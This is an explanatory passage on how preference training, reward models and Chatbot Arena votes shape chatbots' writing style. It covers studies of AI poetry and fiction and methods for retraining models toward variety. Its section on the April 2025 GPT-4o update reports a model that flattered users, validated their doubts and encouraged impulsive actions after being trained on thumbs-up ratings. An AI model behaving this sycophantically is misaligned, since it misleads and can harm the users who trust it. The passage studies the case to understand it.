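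Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 pairs of answers from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair had a list, raters had preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they had preferred it 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have turned that slight advantage for jargon into a strong preference before reinforcement learning could magnify it further. The answers with jargon may also have had better content, since the two answers in a pair could also differ in other ways. In that case, a reward model that learned to reward the jargon itself would be wrong even if every rater had chosen sensibly.

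*Artificial Hivemind* tests reward models in another way. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, and 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs. The scores of six leading reward models matched the average human rating less well where people disagreed, and where the answers were of similar quality. They conclude that reward models handle differences of taste badly. That may be true, but some of the drop is unavoidable. When answers are about equally good, small errors in the ratings can change their order, so even a perfect reward model would match the averages less closely.

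The habits that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied are at least partly removable. They took pairs of answers, rewrote the worse one to include a habit, and trained the reward models further to score the plain answer higher. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, and their scores on a standard test hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Training against lists had made the reward models give lower scores to lists, which people wanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so we don't know how much its writing would have changed.

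### How far formatting sways votes

Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote, provides evidence from people who asked the questions themselves. Its ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each chatbot in place of a reward for each answer. In August 2024 its operators added the style of the answers to the calculation, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains. The probability that answer A wins becomes

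1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ·z))

where s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z lists the differences in style between the answers, and γ says how much each difference sways the vote. The style measures are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is relative, so twenty extra words count for much more in a short answer than in a long one.

Length mattered most by far. Its coefficient was 0.249, so with two equally strong chatbots, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS controlled for length, the coefficient for lists was only 0.031, which adds less than one percentage point to the win rate. The list coefficient rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

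After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed the same. Some chatbots had evidently gained several places from the style of their answers, or from something correlated with style.

LMSYS acknowledges that this last possibility is a problem. A longer answer may contain a worked explanation that users have good reason to prefer, and the calculation would count that preference as an effect of style. Bharadwaj and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping the content the same within each rewritten pair. That may be why lists had a large effect in their experiment but a small one in the Arena, where the two answers also differ in accuracy and many other ways, and both may contain lists.

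The votes also give companies a reason to train the same habits into their chatbots, since a high rank is good publicity. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe a later version of the adjustment that also covers emoji and emotional tone, because recent models in the Arena seemed more expressive than earlier ones. In April 2025 the Arena's operators said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added the public version to the ranking and tightened their rules. Companies that tune their chatbots for the same voters could end up with the same long, cheerful answers without sharing data or copying one another.

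## Readers who rated ChatGPT's poems above those of famous poets

If people like the way chatbots write, a company that changes it could make its product worse. The best evidence that they do comes from two experiments in Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). Readers could not reliably tell ChatGPT's poems from those of ten well-known poets, and readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's higher.

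### The two experiments

The poets were Chaucer, Shakespeare, Samuel Butler, Byron, Whitman, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot, Allen Ginsberg, Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. Porter and Machery took five poems by each from an online database. *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that they avoided each poet's most popular works. They then asked ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5, to "write a short poem in the style of" each poet and kept the first five results regardless of quality, so the findings don't depend on anyone selecting ChatGPT's best work.

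In the first experiment, 1,634 people in the United States took part through Prolific, a website that pays people to participate in research. Each person read five poems by one poet and ChatGPT's five imitations of that poet, and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right 46.6% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from guessing. With more than 16,000 judgements, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readers seem to have noticed real differences between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The five poems they least often judged to be human work were all by real poets.

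In the second experiment, 696 other people rated ten poems from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. The human poems were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky. The AI poems imitated the other five poets, so nobody compared a poet with an imitation of the same poet. Porter and Machery told one group that a named poet had written each poem, told another that an AI program had written each one, and told the third nothing about authorship. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the public data. The table gives its results for how good each poem was.

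| Comparison | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's poems over human poems, readers told nothing | 1.12 |
| Same poems, readers told a poet wrote them over readers told an AI did | 0.81 |
| Poems that a reader believed were human over poems the reader believed were AI, readers told nothing | 0.89 |

The 230 readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems gave ChatGPT's an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18. That is a large gap on a seven-point scale, but it is based on only five poems of each kind, and one of the human poems was by Chaucer. Four of the five Chaucer poems in the collection were in the original Middle English, which most readers would find difficult, so his poem may have lowered the human average, but it can't explain the whole gap. Even if every reader had given it the lowest possible rating, the other four human poems would have averaged 4.98,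 still below ChatGPT's.

### The effect of naming the author

The readers who thought an AI had written all the poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, regardless of who had written them, according to Nature Asia's press release *AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる*. Fame may explain some of this effect, because the other readers saw a well-known poet's name and were not just told that the author was human.

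Nobody in the experiment had correct information about all ten poems. If labels change the ratings of both kinds of poem equally, correct labels would reduce ChatGPT's lead from 1.12 points to about 0.3. So the blind ratings probably overstate how well ChatGPT would do against Dickinson with readers who knew who wrote each poem.

Chatbot users, though, usually choose between one AI poem and another, such as a rhymed poem and an unrhymed one. They know the chatbot wrote both, so any dislike of AI authorship should lower both ratings without changing which poem they prefer. Blind ratings are therefore still useful evidence about whether people like ChatGPT's *style*.

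The readers who weren't told who wrote the poems guessed the author of each one after rating it. For each extra point they gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a person wrote it. The increase was almost the same for human poems and ChatGPT's. Chen and colleagues suggest that people take their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, but readers may also enjoy a poem more because they already suspect that a person wrote it. The two labelled groups show that belief about the author can change a rating, but nobody manipulated enjoyment to test whether it changes belief about the author.

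Readers' explanations from the first experiment suggest that some used a poem's quality to judge who wrote it. When an explanation mentioned something like beauty, emotion or meaning, the reader had judged the poem human-written 90% of the time, compared with 7% when it used words such as "generic" or "soulless". Only about one explanation in eight contained either kind of word, so most readers may have had other reasons.

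Porter and Machery argue that readers rated ChatGPT's poems higher because the poems were simpler. A poem with one clear mood or theme is easy to appreciate on a quick reading, whereas Eliot's poems often require study. In the first experiment, readers wrote "doesn't make sense" more often about human poems than about ChatGPT's. Because readers expected to prefer human poetry, they took the poems they could follow for human work and the difficult ones for incoherent machine output.

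### Davis's reply

Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had tried to get blank verse from ChatGPT, read the whole collection and disagreed with much of what people concluded from it. In *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) found hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems. One just quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and another began with a whole stanza by Dickinson. Excluding the Chaucer quotation, 42 of the 49 poems were in four-line stanzas, and 43 used the simplest rhyme schemes.

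Davis also objected to the word "indistinguishable" in the title. He proposed a rule that attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right for about 88% of the human poems and about 88% of ChatGPT's. Five of the six human poems it gets wrong are sonnets by Shakespeare. Davis devised the rule after studying these poems, so it might do worse on ChatGPT's other work, but it was also right for 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of poetry in English. He thinks readers would have done very well if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

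This is a good objection to the title, but it doesn't change the result that readers did not tell the poems apart. They could have used the rhymes as a clue, but most didn't know enough about poetry or about ChatGPT to do so. About 90% read poetry no more than a few times a year, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they had to judge. Those who reported more experience did no better, though there can't have been many experts among them.

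Davis accepts both the finding about the ratings and Porter and Machery's explanation for it. He considers it close to an objective truth that Whitman's real poem is better than ChatGPT's imitation, but adds that it may be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful, shallow one. His reply therefore doesn't show that readers were mistaken about what they enjoyed.

The human poems were rather difficult, which limits how far the finding extends. Davis thinks that more popular poets, such as Longfellow, Robert Frost and Dorothy Parker, might have done better against ChatGPT. If so, readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier. A developer could then vary the form of a model's poems while keeping the clarity that readers like.

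The experiment can't show whether these readers liked the rhyme either, because ChatGPT's poems combined rhyme with simple vocabulary, regular metre and a clear message. To find out, researchers would need pairs of equally easy poems, one rhymed and one unrhymed.

Davis also noticed that, apart from the sonnets, ChatGPT's imitations had none of the style of the poets it was supposed to imitate. He described them as the work of an untalented poet who had read a one-sentence summary of each author. The ratings could not measure this failure, because readers who hadn't asked for a poem in Whitman's style could enjoy the result without noticing that it didn't resemble Whitman.

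Readers also misjudged poetry long before chatbots. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment, published in 1929, in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Some praised what Orwell called "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, and many disliked poems by John Donne, D. H. Lawrence and Gerard Manley Hopkins. Orwell thought most of them would have revered Donne if they had seen his name. Evidently, the liking for easier verse and the influence of a famous name are not limited to comparisons with AI.

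Even so, some of the disagreement may reflect taste rather than a lack of skill. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, the poetry professor Lisa Russ Spaar recalls that she loved Eliot's *The Waste Land* at school, while her sisters, who are now doctors, detested it. An average rating of 4.18 could come from many readers who mildly liked the human poems, or from a few who loved them and others who hated them. Only in the second case would a chatbot that always wrote simpler poems fail a distinct group of users.

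### Newer models and more practised readers

The closest thing to a replication with a newer model used Czech poetry. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, cut sixteen published poems at a natural break and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. They used the first stanza it produced, unedited. Each of 126 native speakers then read sixteen stanzas, some by the model and some by the original poets, but never both versions of the same stanza.

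The readers identified the author correctly 45.8% of the time. They also liked the model's stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on average, against 1.4 for the poets'. The five possible answers were apparently scored from 0 to 4, so 2.0 would mean "I can't decide". On average, then, they were neutral about the AI stanzas and somewhat disliked the human ones, which is weaker support for the model's style than the American ratings.

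The results fit the idea that readers favour clear poems. For contemporary poetry, readers scored GPT-4.5's stanzas 2.49 for making sense and the poets' 1.61. For nonsense verse, where readers expect less sense, the scores were closer, at 1.80 and 1.71. However, a human stanza taken from the middle of a poem may depend on earlier lines that readers hadn't seen, which could have made the human poetry seem more obscure than it is.

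GPT-4.5 also rhymed more than the contemporary poets. It continued one free-verse poem, about a jellyfish museum, in rhyme that Marklová and colleagues compare to clichéd romantic verse. As with ChatGPT's imitations of Whitman, readers could like such a stanza without knowing that it matched the original poem poorly.

The Chinese newspaper 新京报 reported a similar result for fiction in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). In a Villanova University study, 1,682 readers judged three human stories and three AI versions based on them, and found the AI versions more immersive. Because the AI worked from human stories, this is stronger evidence that it can make a story engaging than that it can invent one.

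Practised readers don't always recognise AI poetry. For *Creating a digital poet*, 50 humanities students and graduates judged Hebrew poems by established poets and by the model that researchers had coached for seven months. They called 54% of the poets' work human and 52% of the model's, which is no better than guessing. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 readers with some knowledge of English poetry were right less than half the time about each kind of poem. They tended to rate poems they found clearer as more original (a correlation of 0.68). The paper gives two very different error rates for the human poems, 57.5% and 83.3%, so its exact figures need some caution.

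Five people who had majored in Korean literature were much less impressed by a language model's poems. For *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), each ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human poetry. Each set had one poem by a person, one by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with an ordinary prompt, and one by GPT-5.2 with guidance on form. A first place earned two points and a second place one, for a maximum of 80. The human poems averaged 48.8 points per judge, the guided ones 45.0 and those from the ordinary prompt 26.2. GPT-5.2 could evidently write more natural poems than it did by default.

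That study measured how human the poems seemed, not how much the judges liked them, and the Hebrew study also tested recognition. There is much less direct evidence about which poems practised readers enjoy, though studies of stories suggest that their tastes may differ from other people's. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) compared five sets of judgements and found that a group of mostly lay readers gave more weight to features such as readability and varied vocabulary, while experts tended to judge by other features. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), lay judges often explained their choices by saying the prose "flows well", whereas experts usually preferred human writing to that of models prompted with examples.

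These studies suggest that Porter and Machery's result isn't peculiar to GPT-3.5 or to English. Many people who don't often read poetry seem to like simple poems when they first read them. But a chatbot's raters may have the same first impressions, so a developer can't learn from this evidence whether people would still like the poems after reading many of them.

### First impressions and considered preferences

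The people in the rating experiment were paid to read poems they had not asked for. Someone who wants a verse for a birthday card may value clarity even more than they did, while someone who reads poetry for pleasure may want a poem that rewards a second reading. Porter and Machery write that the complexity of the human poems is part of their appeal because it rewards study. A single rating given soon after the first reading can't measure what readers gain from that study.

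How people read may also matter. Spaar points out that silent readers can miss a poem's music. ChatGPT's regular rhymes are obvious on the page, but a reader might need to hear an irregular poem read aloud to notice how its sounds work.

Walsh and colleagues found ChatGPT's poetry much more uniform than human poetry, and Davis noticed that all five imitations of Eliot contained the word "city" or "cityscape". Each reader rated five AI poems, but separately, and each poem imitated a different poet. Readers rated how good each poem was, not whether they wanted more of the same kind. People in the first experiment saw five imitations of one poet together, but their task was to identify the author.

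A small amount of boredom could reverse the ratings. For example, a reader might give the first rhymed poem 5.30 and each further one a quarter of a point less than the last, while giving every poem in a more varied set 4.18. The sixth rhymed poem would then score below the varied poems, and over ten poems the two averages would be almost equal. Nobody has measured how fast readers tire of ChatGPT's poems, and familiarity might make some people like them more, as the mere-exposure effect would suggest.

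### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter people too much, and OpenAI learned how misleading users' immediate approval can be. The company had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training its GPT-4o model. These users were rating answers to their own questions, which avoided one of the usual problems with paid raters.

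According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well in most of the company's tests, and a small group of users seemed to like it in a trial that covered ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. The company trusted the users' response and released the update on 24 and 25 April.

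By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Besides flattering users, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later added that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said that more recent training data and changes to the model's memory may also have contributed. We therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings.

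Such a change could have a large effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 less than a plain one on the main reward but 0.5 more on user approval. With the main reward alone and β = 0.1, the best solution to the training objective makes flattering answers about a twentieth as common, relative to plain ones, as they were in the reference model. If the developer averages the two rewards, the flattering answer scores 0.1 more, and the best solution makes it 2.7 times as common. The approval reward therefore doesn't need to be very strong to change the model's behaviour once another reward stops counteracting it.

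The case also suggests caution about the earlier experiment in which people chose flattering answers only about half the time. Those judges were comparing answers to questions other people might ask, and praise may appeal more to the person who receives it. Only ratings from actual users would show whether it does.

A sycophantic model that encourages impulsive decisions can harm someone who enjoys its answers, so a company has a reason to remove the behaviour whether or not users like it, whereas a predictable poem is at worst dull. OpenAI also gave no figures showing that users who had approved of the update later changed their minds. The case shows that favourable early tests can miss a serious problem, but not that people who like ChatGPT's poems on first reading will come to dislike them.

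OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let expert testers' concerns block a release even when user tests looked good. For poetry, that would mean giving some weight to people who notice the repetition before most users do. A company would still have to check that it was not just replacing its users' taste with its experts'.

### Evidence of a lasting preference

As with jokes, developers could ask people to choose between sets of poems, such as ten rhymed ones and ten in various forms that are equally easy to understand. If readers preferred the rhymed poem in most single comparisons but the varied set overall, the ratings used in training would fail to capture readers' preference for variety.

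Finding out whether readers still like a style after long use would take a different test. A company could randomly give new users one of two default styles for several months, then let everyone try both and choose which to keep. If users who had been given the rhyming default chose it about as often as people new to both styles, their liking for it would have lasted through repeated use. The company would also have to count the users who stopped asking for poems, because those who disliked their default most might have left before the final choice.

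Even without an experiment, people's requests can show what they want. Users with a definite idea may specify rhyme or free verse, and follow-up messages show what they want changed, as when Crum told ChatGPT not to rhyme. The edits people make before sending a poem to someone are perhaps better evidence, because they take effort. Someone who repeatedly removes the cheerful last stanza probably doesn't want it, even if they gave the poem a thumbs-up.

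Silence is harder to interpret, because a user who accepts a rhymed poem without comment may be delighted with it, may not care, or may not know that the model can write anything else. Companies could help find out which by occasionally offering a second poem in a different form and recording which one people use. They would need to make the offer at random, because people who look for an alternative are more likely to be unhappy with the first poem.

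## Models retrained for variety or for literary style

Comparing ChatGPT's poems with those of famous poets shows which poems readers like better, but not whether they would prefer a chatbot that wrote differently. Researchers can test that directly by retraining a model to drop a habit and asking people whether they like the new writing as much. If they do, developers can remove the habit without making the writing less appealing. If they like it less, the habit was giving them something they wanted, however the model acquired it.

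Testing these models requires human judges. Researchers who retrain models for variety often use a reward model to measure quality, but the reward model is trained on earlier ratings. If the raters favoured familiar text, it will probably give lower scores to original stories that readers would enjoy. It may also give high scores to writing that people dislike.

### Choosing different pairs

Three of the methods are changes to DPO. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, DPO minimises

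−ln σ(m), where m = β ln[π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l) / π_ref(l)]

and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). The loss falls as m rises, so training makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, compared with the reference model. The formula treats a winner that resembles every other good answer the same as one that resembles none of them.

In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a team at Meta kept this formula but changed how the pairs are chosen. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. DivPO instead picks the most unusual of the answers that score close to the best as the winner, and the most typical of those that score close to the worst as the loser.

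A setting called ρ determines how close to the highest or lowest score an answer must be to qualify as the winner or loser. If goldfish poems score from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, the winner is the most unusual poem with a score of at least 7, and the loser is the most typical one with a score of 3 or less. When ρ is zero, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO. The researchers tried three ways of finding unusual answers: low probability under the model, rare words, and another language model's assessment.

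In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B invented people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. GPT-4o, given the same task, produced only 38 occupations for 10,000 people. Llama's reward during training depended only on whether the answer had the right format, so it favoured no name over another. Even so, the version of DPO that kept training on the model's latest answers reduced the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations from 24% to 9%. The equivalent version of DivPO raised it to 54%.

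The 24% makes the original model look somewhat more varied than it was, because fewer than half of its 10,000 answers had the right format and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. But the DPO model produced fewer distinct names, cities and occupations in total from more than twice as many valid answers, so its variety did fall. As in the 1-or-2 experiment, this happened even though there was no rater's taste to learn from.

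The 74.6% increase in story diversity reported in the abstract is less impressive than it sounds, because it comes from an experiment in which models listed five keywords for a story title. For "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58 different words, none of which appeared more than five times. When the original Llama model turned such lists into one-paragraph stories, the stories based on DivPO's keywords contained only about 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's.

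Counting distinct words is also a poor way to tell whether stories differ, as results from the Olmo 3 models showed. Only a reward model scored the stories for quality, giving the DivPO stories 0.160 and the DPO stories 0.164. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore show that a small change in how developers choose pairs can prevent much of the narrowing, but they don't show that readers like the resulting stories.

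### Giving unusual winners more weight

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), researchers led by a team at Midjourney kept the pairs but changed how much each one counts. They used WritingPrompts, a Reddit collection where several people write stories for the same prompt and readers vote on them. The story with more votes is the winner of each pair. The researchers multiplied the pair's loss by a weight that depends on how much the winner differs from the other stories for that prompt, in meaning, style or both.

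They rescaled the weights for each prompt so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1. Four stories might get weights of 0, 0.67, 1.33 and 2. The most unusual story then counts twice as much as an average one when it wins, and the most typical story doesn't count as a winner.

Chung and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these stories. Even with ordinary SFT or DPO, the models wrote more varied stories than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suspect this is because the training data has many human stories for each prompt, which fits the evidence that training on a narrow set of examples makes a model's output less varied. The weights increased variety further. The Decoder reports a gain of 23%, with a 5% drop in a quality score.

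That score came from a reward model trained to predict Reddit votes. It rated chatbots' stories above the human stories in the test data, so its scores may not be a good measure of fiction. People also compared sets of four stories from the weighted model and GPT-4o. They said the best story was in the weighted model's set 68% of the time and in GPT-4o's 24% of the time. They found the weighted model's set more diverse every time.

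The comparison with ordinary DPO is more informative, because both models were trained on the same stories. The judges picked the weighted model's set as more diverse 62% of the time and the DPO model's 26% of the time. They picked the weighted model's set as having the best story 50% of the time and the DPO model's 34%. That difference could be chance, but there was no clear loss of quality from the added variety.

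However, the judges were five of the paper's authors. They didn't know which model had written each set, but they may have recognised the kind of story their model wrote. They also read only summaries, so they couldn't judge the prose. And a more varied set is more likely to contain one outstanding story, even if its average story is no better. Such a set may suit a user looking for ideas, but it doesn't help someone who asks for one story.

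Some of the weighted model's variety may come from stories that don't follow the prompt. One prompt was a line of dialogue addressed to a new king who is shaking. Three of GPT-4o's four stories were about a new king or heir struggling with doubt or fear. The weighted model wrote about a president, a couple sheltering from a storm, a bear prince, and a child whose family hunts marine spirits. The bear prince fits the prompt in a fresh way, but the summary of the last story mentions no king or similar figure.

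### Asking raters about creativity

Researchers can also change the result by asking raters to judge creativity. For *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues collected more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 creativity tests, such as inventing metaphors or unusual uses for objects. At least two people had rated each answer for creativity. From the English answers, the researchers made about 42,000 pairs and marked the more creative answer in each as the preferred one.

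They also weighted the pairs, by the sum

λ_d × diversity + λ_n × novelty + λ_s × surprise + λ_q × quality

Each λ controls how much one feature of the winning answer matters. Diversity is the answer's average distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty depends on how much the answer's words differ in meaning from one another, compared with the words within each of those other answers. Surprise is how unpredictable the answer is to a separate model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. The quality score comes from a reward model.

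The surprise term works against typicality bias by giving more weight to preferred answers that are less predictable. Rewarding a model directly for surprising text would risk encouraging nonsense, since scrambled words are very surprising. The surprise term carries little of that risk because it applies only to answers that people had already rated as more creative.

The researchers trained the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Even without special weights, DPO on the creativity ratings made the answers more novel, varied and surprising than those of existing chatbots, including GPT-4o. This supports the view that what raters look for affects how creative a model becomes. But people had written all the answers in the pairs, which could also explain some of the improvement.

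In 320 blind comparisons, people judged the version weighted for novelty, diversity and surprise more creative than all four models it was compared with, including GPT-4o. They didn't know that a machine had written the texts. However, the comparisons covered only four prompts from a sentence-completion task, and people weren't asked which text they preferred. The quality scores came from a reward model trained on the same creativity ratings, so they don't independently measure quality.

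In a later test by another team, GPT-5 mini scored stories from Ismayilzada and colleagues' Llama version at 3.09 out of 5 for relevance to the prompt, compared with 3.99 for Meta's own chat model. These scores also come from a model, but they suggest that some of the gain in creativity came from letting the stories stray from the prompt.

### Bringing back the base model

The later test, *CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026), uses SFT and no comparisons. A base model and its chat version take turns writing each example answer. The base model chooses the next token where many continuations are plausible, and the chat model handles punctuation and the more predictable tokens. Special markers surround the base model's parts. The chat model then learns from about 12,000 of these answers, including the markers, so that it can later insert them itself and switch to more adventurous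 wording.

The table shows the results for Llama, whose examples came from its own base and chat versions, and for the larger Qwen3, whose examples came from an older model. "Effective answers" is the Vendi score. GPT-5 mini scored relevance from 1 to 5, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scored the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Effective answers | Relevance | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
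| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 2.9 | 3.99 | 5.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 4.7 | 3.39 | 6.65 |
| Qwen3 32B, original | 2.5 | 4.76 | 7.39 |
| Qwen3 32B, retrained | 3.3 | 4.01 | 6.32 |

Both models became more varied and less relevant, but the writing score rose for Llama and fell for Qwen3. Alibaba hasn't released a base version of Qwen3 32B, so the researchers used examples from Qwen2.5 32B, which may explain the fall. The abstract's claim that the method works "without sacrificing quality" is too strong for Qwen3, the larger model.

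Three students compared sets of five very short stories from the two Llama models. They found the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, though the second result could be due to chance. They agreed with one another about quality slightly less than chance would predict, so Sahu and colleagues relied on models to judge it. Only 14 prompts went to all three students, so their disagreement doesn't show that the two Llama models wrote equally well.

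Developers may want to preserve variety for reasons unrelated to fiction. Sahu and colleagues retrained one version of Qwen3 8B for creativity, then gave it and the ordinary version the same reinforcement learning on maths problems. On a separate set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.8% for the retrained version and from 43.2% to 43.8% for the ordinary one. A model that tries more approaches during training has more chances to find one that works.

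All these methods still train on single answers, even when they use other answers to choose or weight them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the rest of the batch. This addresses Christiano's point that the usual reward doesn't depend on a model's other answers. A language model labels each story's genre, style and tone, and the reward is higher when the batch is spread evenly across the categories and the story's names don't appear in other stories. With nine genres and eighteen stories, the ideal is two stories in each genre. A story gets this reward only if it meets a minimum standard of quality.

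Before that, they train the base model on 18 million tokens of fiction. This weakens its ability to follow instructions, so they add back part of the difference between the original chat and base models:

new weights = fiction-trained base weights + s × (chat weights − base weights)

The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how much of its post-training a model keeps. A high value restores more of the chat model's ability to follow instructions but can undo some of the variety gained from the fiction. Across two model families, the full method beat the alternatives on diversity measures by more than 9% on average. GX-Chen and colleagues' modified reward and verbalized sampling also increase variety, but neither is designed to produce a particular mix of genres or styles.

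### GPT-4o fine-tuned on novelists

The best evidence on whether people like a retrained model's prose comes from a study of blandness rather than variety. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, along with twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage.

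The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained the model to write the passage from the description. They excluded from the training data the passages that the writers and models had to imitate. The training was supervised fine-tuning on human prose, with no raters or reward model.

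The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Writers never judged their own work. In separate tasks, readers chose the better-written passage and the one closer to the author's style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
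|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The study describes the trained writers' initial preference for human passages as six- to eight-fold, which is misleading. Its odds ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because writers chose one or the other, these odds are reciprocals, and the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. For quality, the ratio of 0.13 means that writers chose the human passage about 73% of the time, nearly three times as often as the AI one.

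After GPT-4o underwent supervised fine-tuning, the trained writers slightly preferred its passages, so the prose they had disliked was not the best it could produce. The fine-tuning and the writing together cost a median of $81 per author.

The general readers' choices matter more for deciding whether the default style is what users want. They slightly preferred the prompted models' prose to the human writers', and they preferred the fine-tuned prose to the human writers' by a larger margin. If both comparisons used the same human passages and the Bradley–Terry model held, general readers would choose the fine-tuned passage over the prompted one about 63% of the time, and trained writers about 79% of the time. These are rough estimates because nobody compared the two directly, and the prompted passages came from three models and covered 20 more authors.

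Part of the improvement seems to come from removing the usual chatbot style. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those that Pangram rated as more AI-like. General readers were much less sensitive to this. Cliché density explained about 16% of the effect on trained writers, so they must have been reacting mostly to something else.

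Fine-tuning also taught the model more about each author, which could have improved the passages even if the chatbot style had done no harm. But the fine-tuned models did about equally well whether an author had written a lot or a little, which counts against that explanation. To separate the two effects, researchers could fine-tune a model on books by other authors and give it the same prompts. If readers still preferred its prose, the improvement would have to come from something other than knowledge of the imitated author.

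The study shows that fine-tuning could remove the default style without making the prose less popular with either group, at least for this task. It can't show that RLHF caused the style, because GPT-4o had been through both SFT and preference tuning before Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned it, and new examples can mask a style learned at either stage.

### Where trained and general readers differ

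General readers preferred the default prose to passages by trained writers, but the writers who judged it disagreed. A company that relied on general readers alone would therefore have had little reason to change the default. The writers noticed a fault that the general readers didn't penalise, and fixing it through fine-tuning produced prose that both groups liked, though the general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin than the writers did.

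The general readers also disagreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages. Their agreement was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 57% therefore isn't evidence of one taste that most people share. It may combine the choices of people who like the chatbot style with those of people who don't, or it may include many careless choices.

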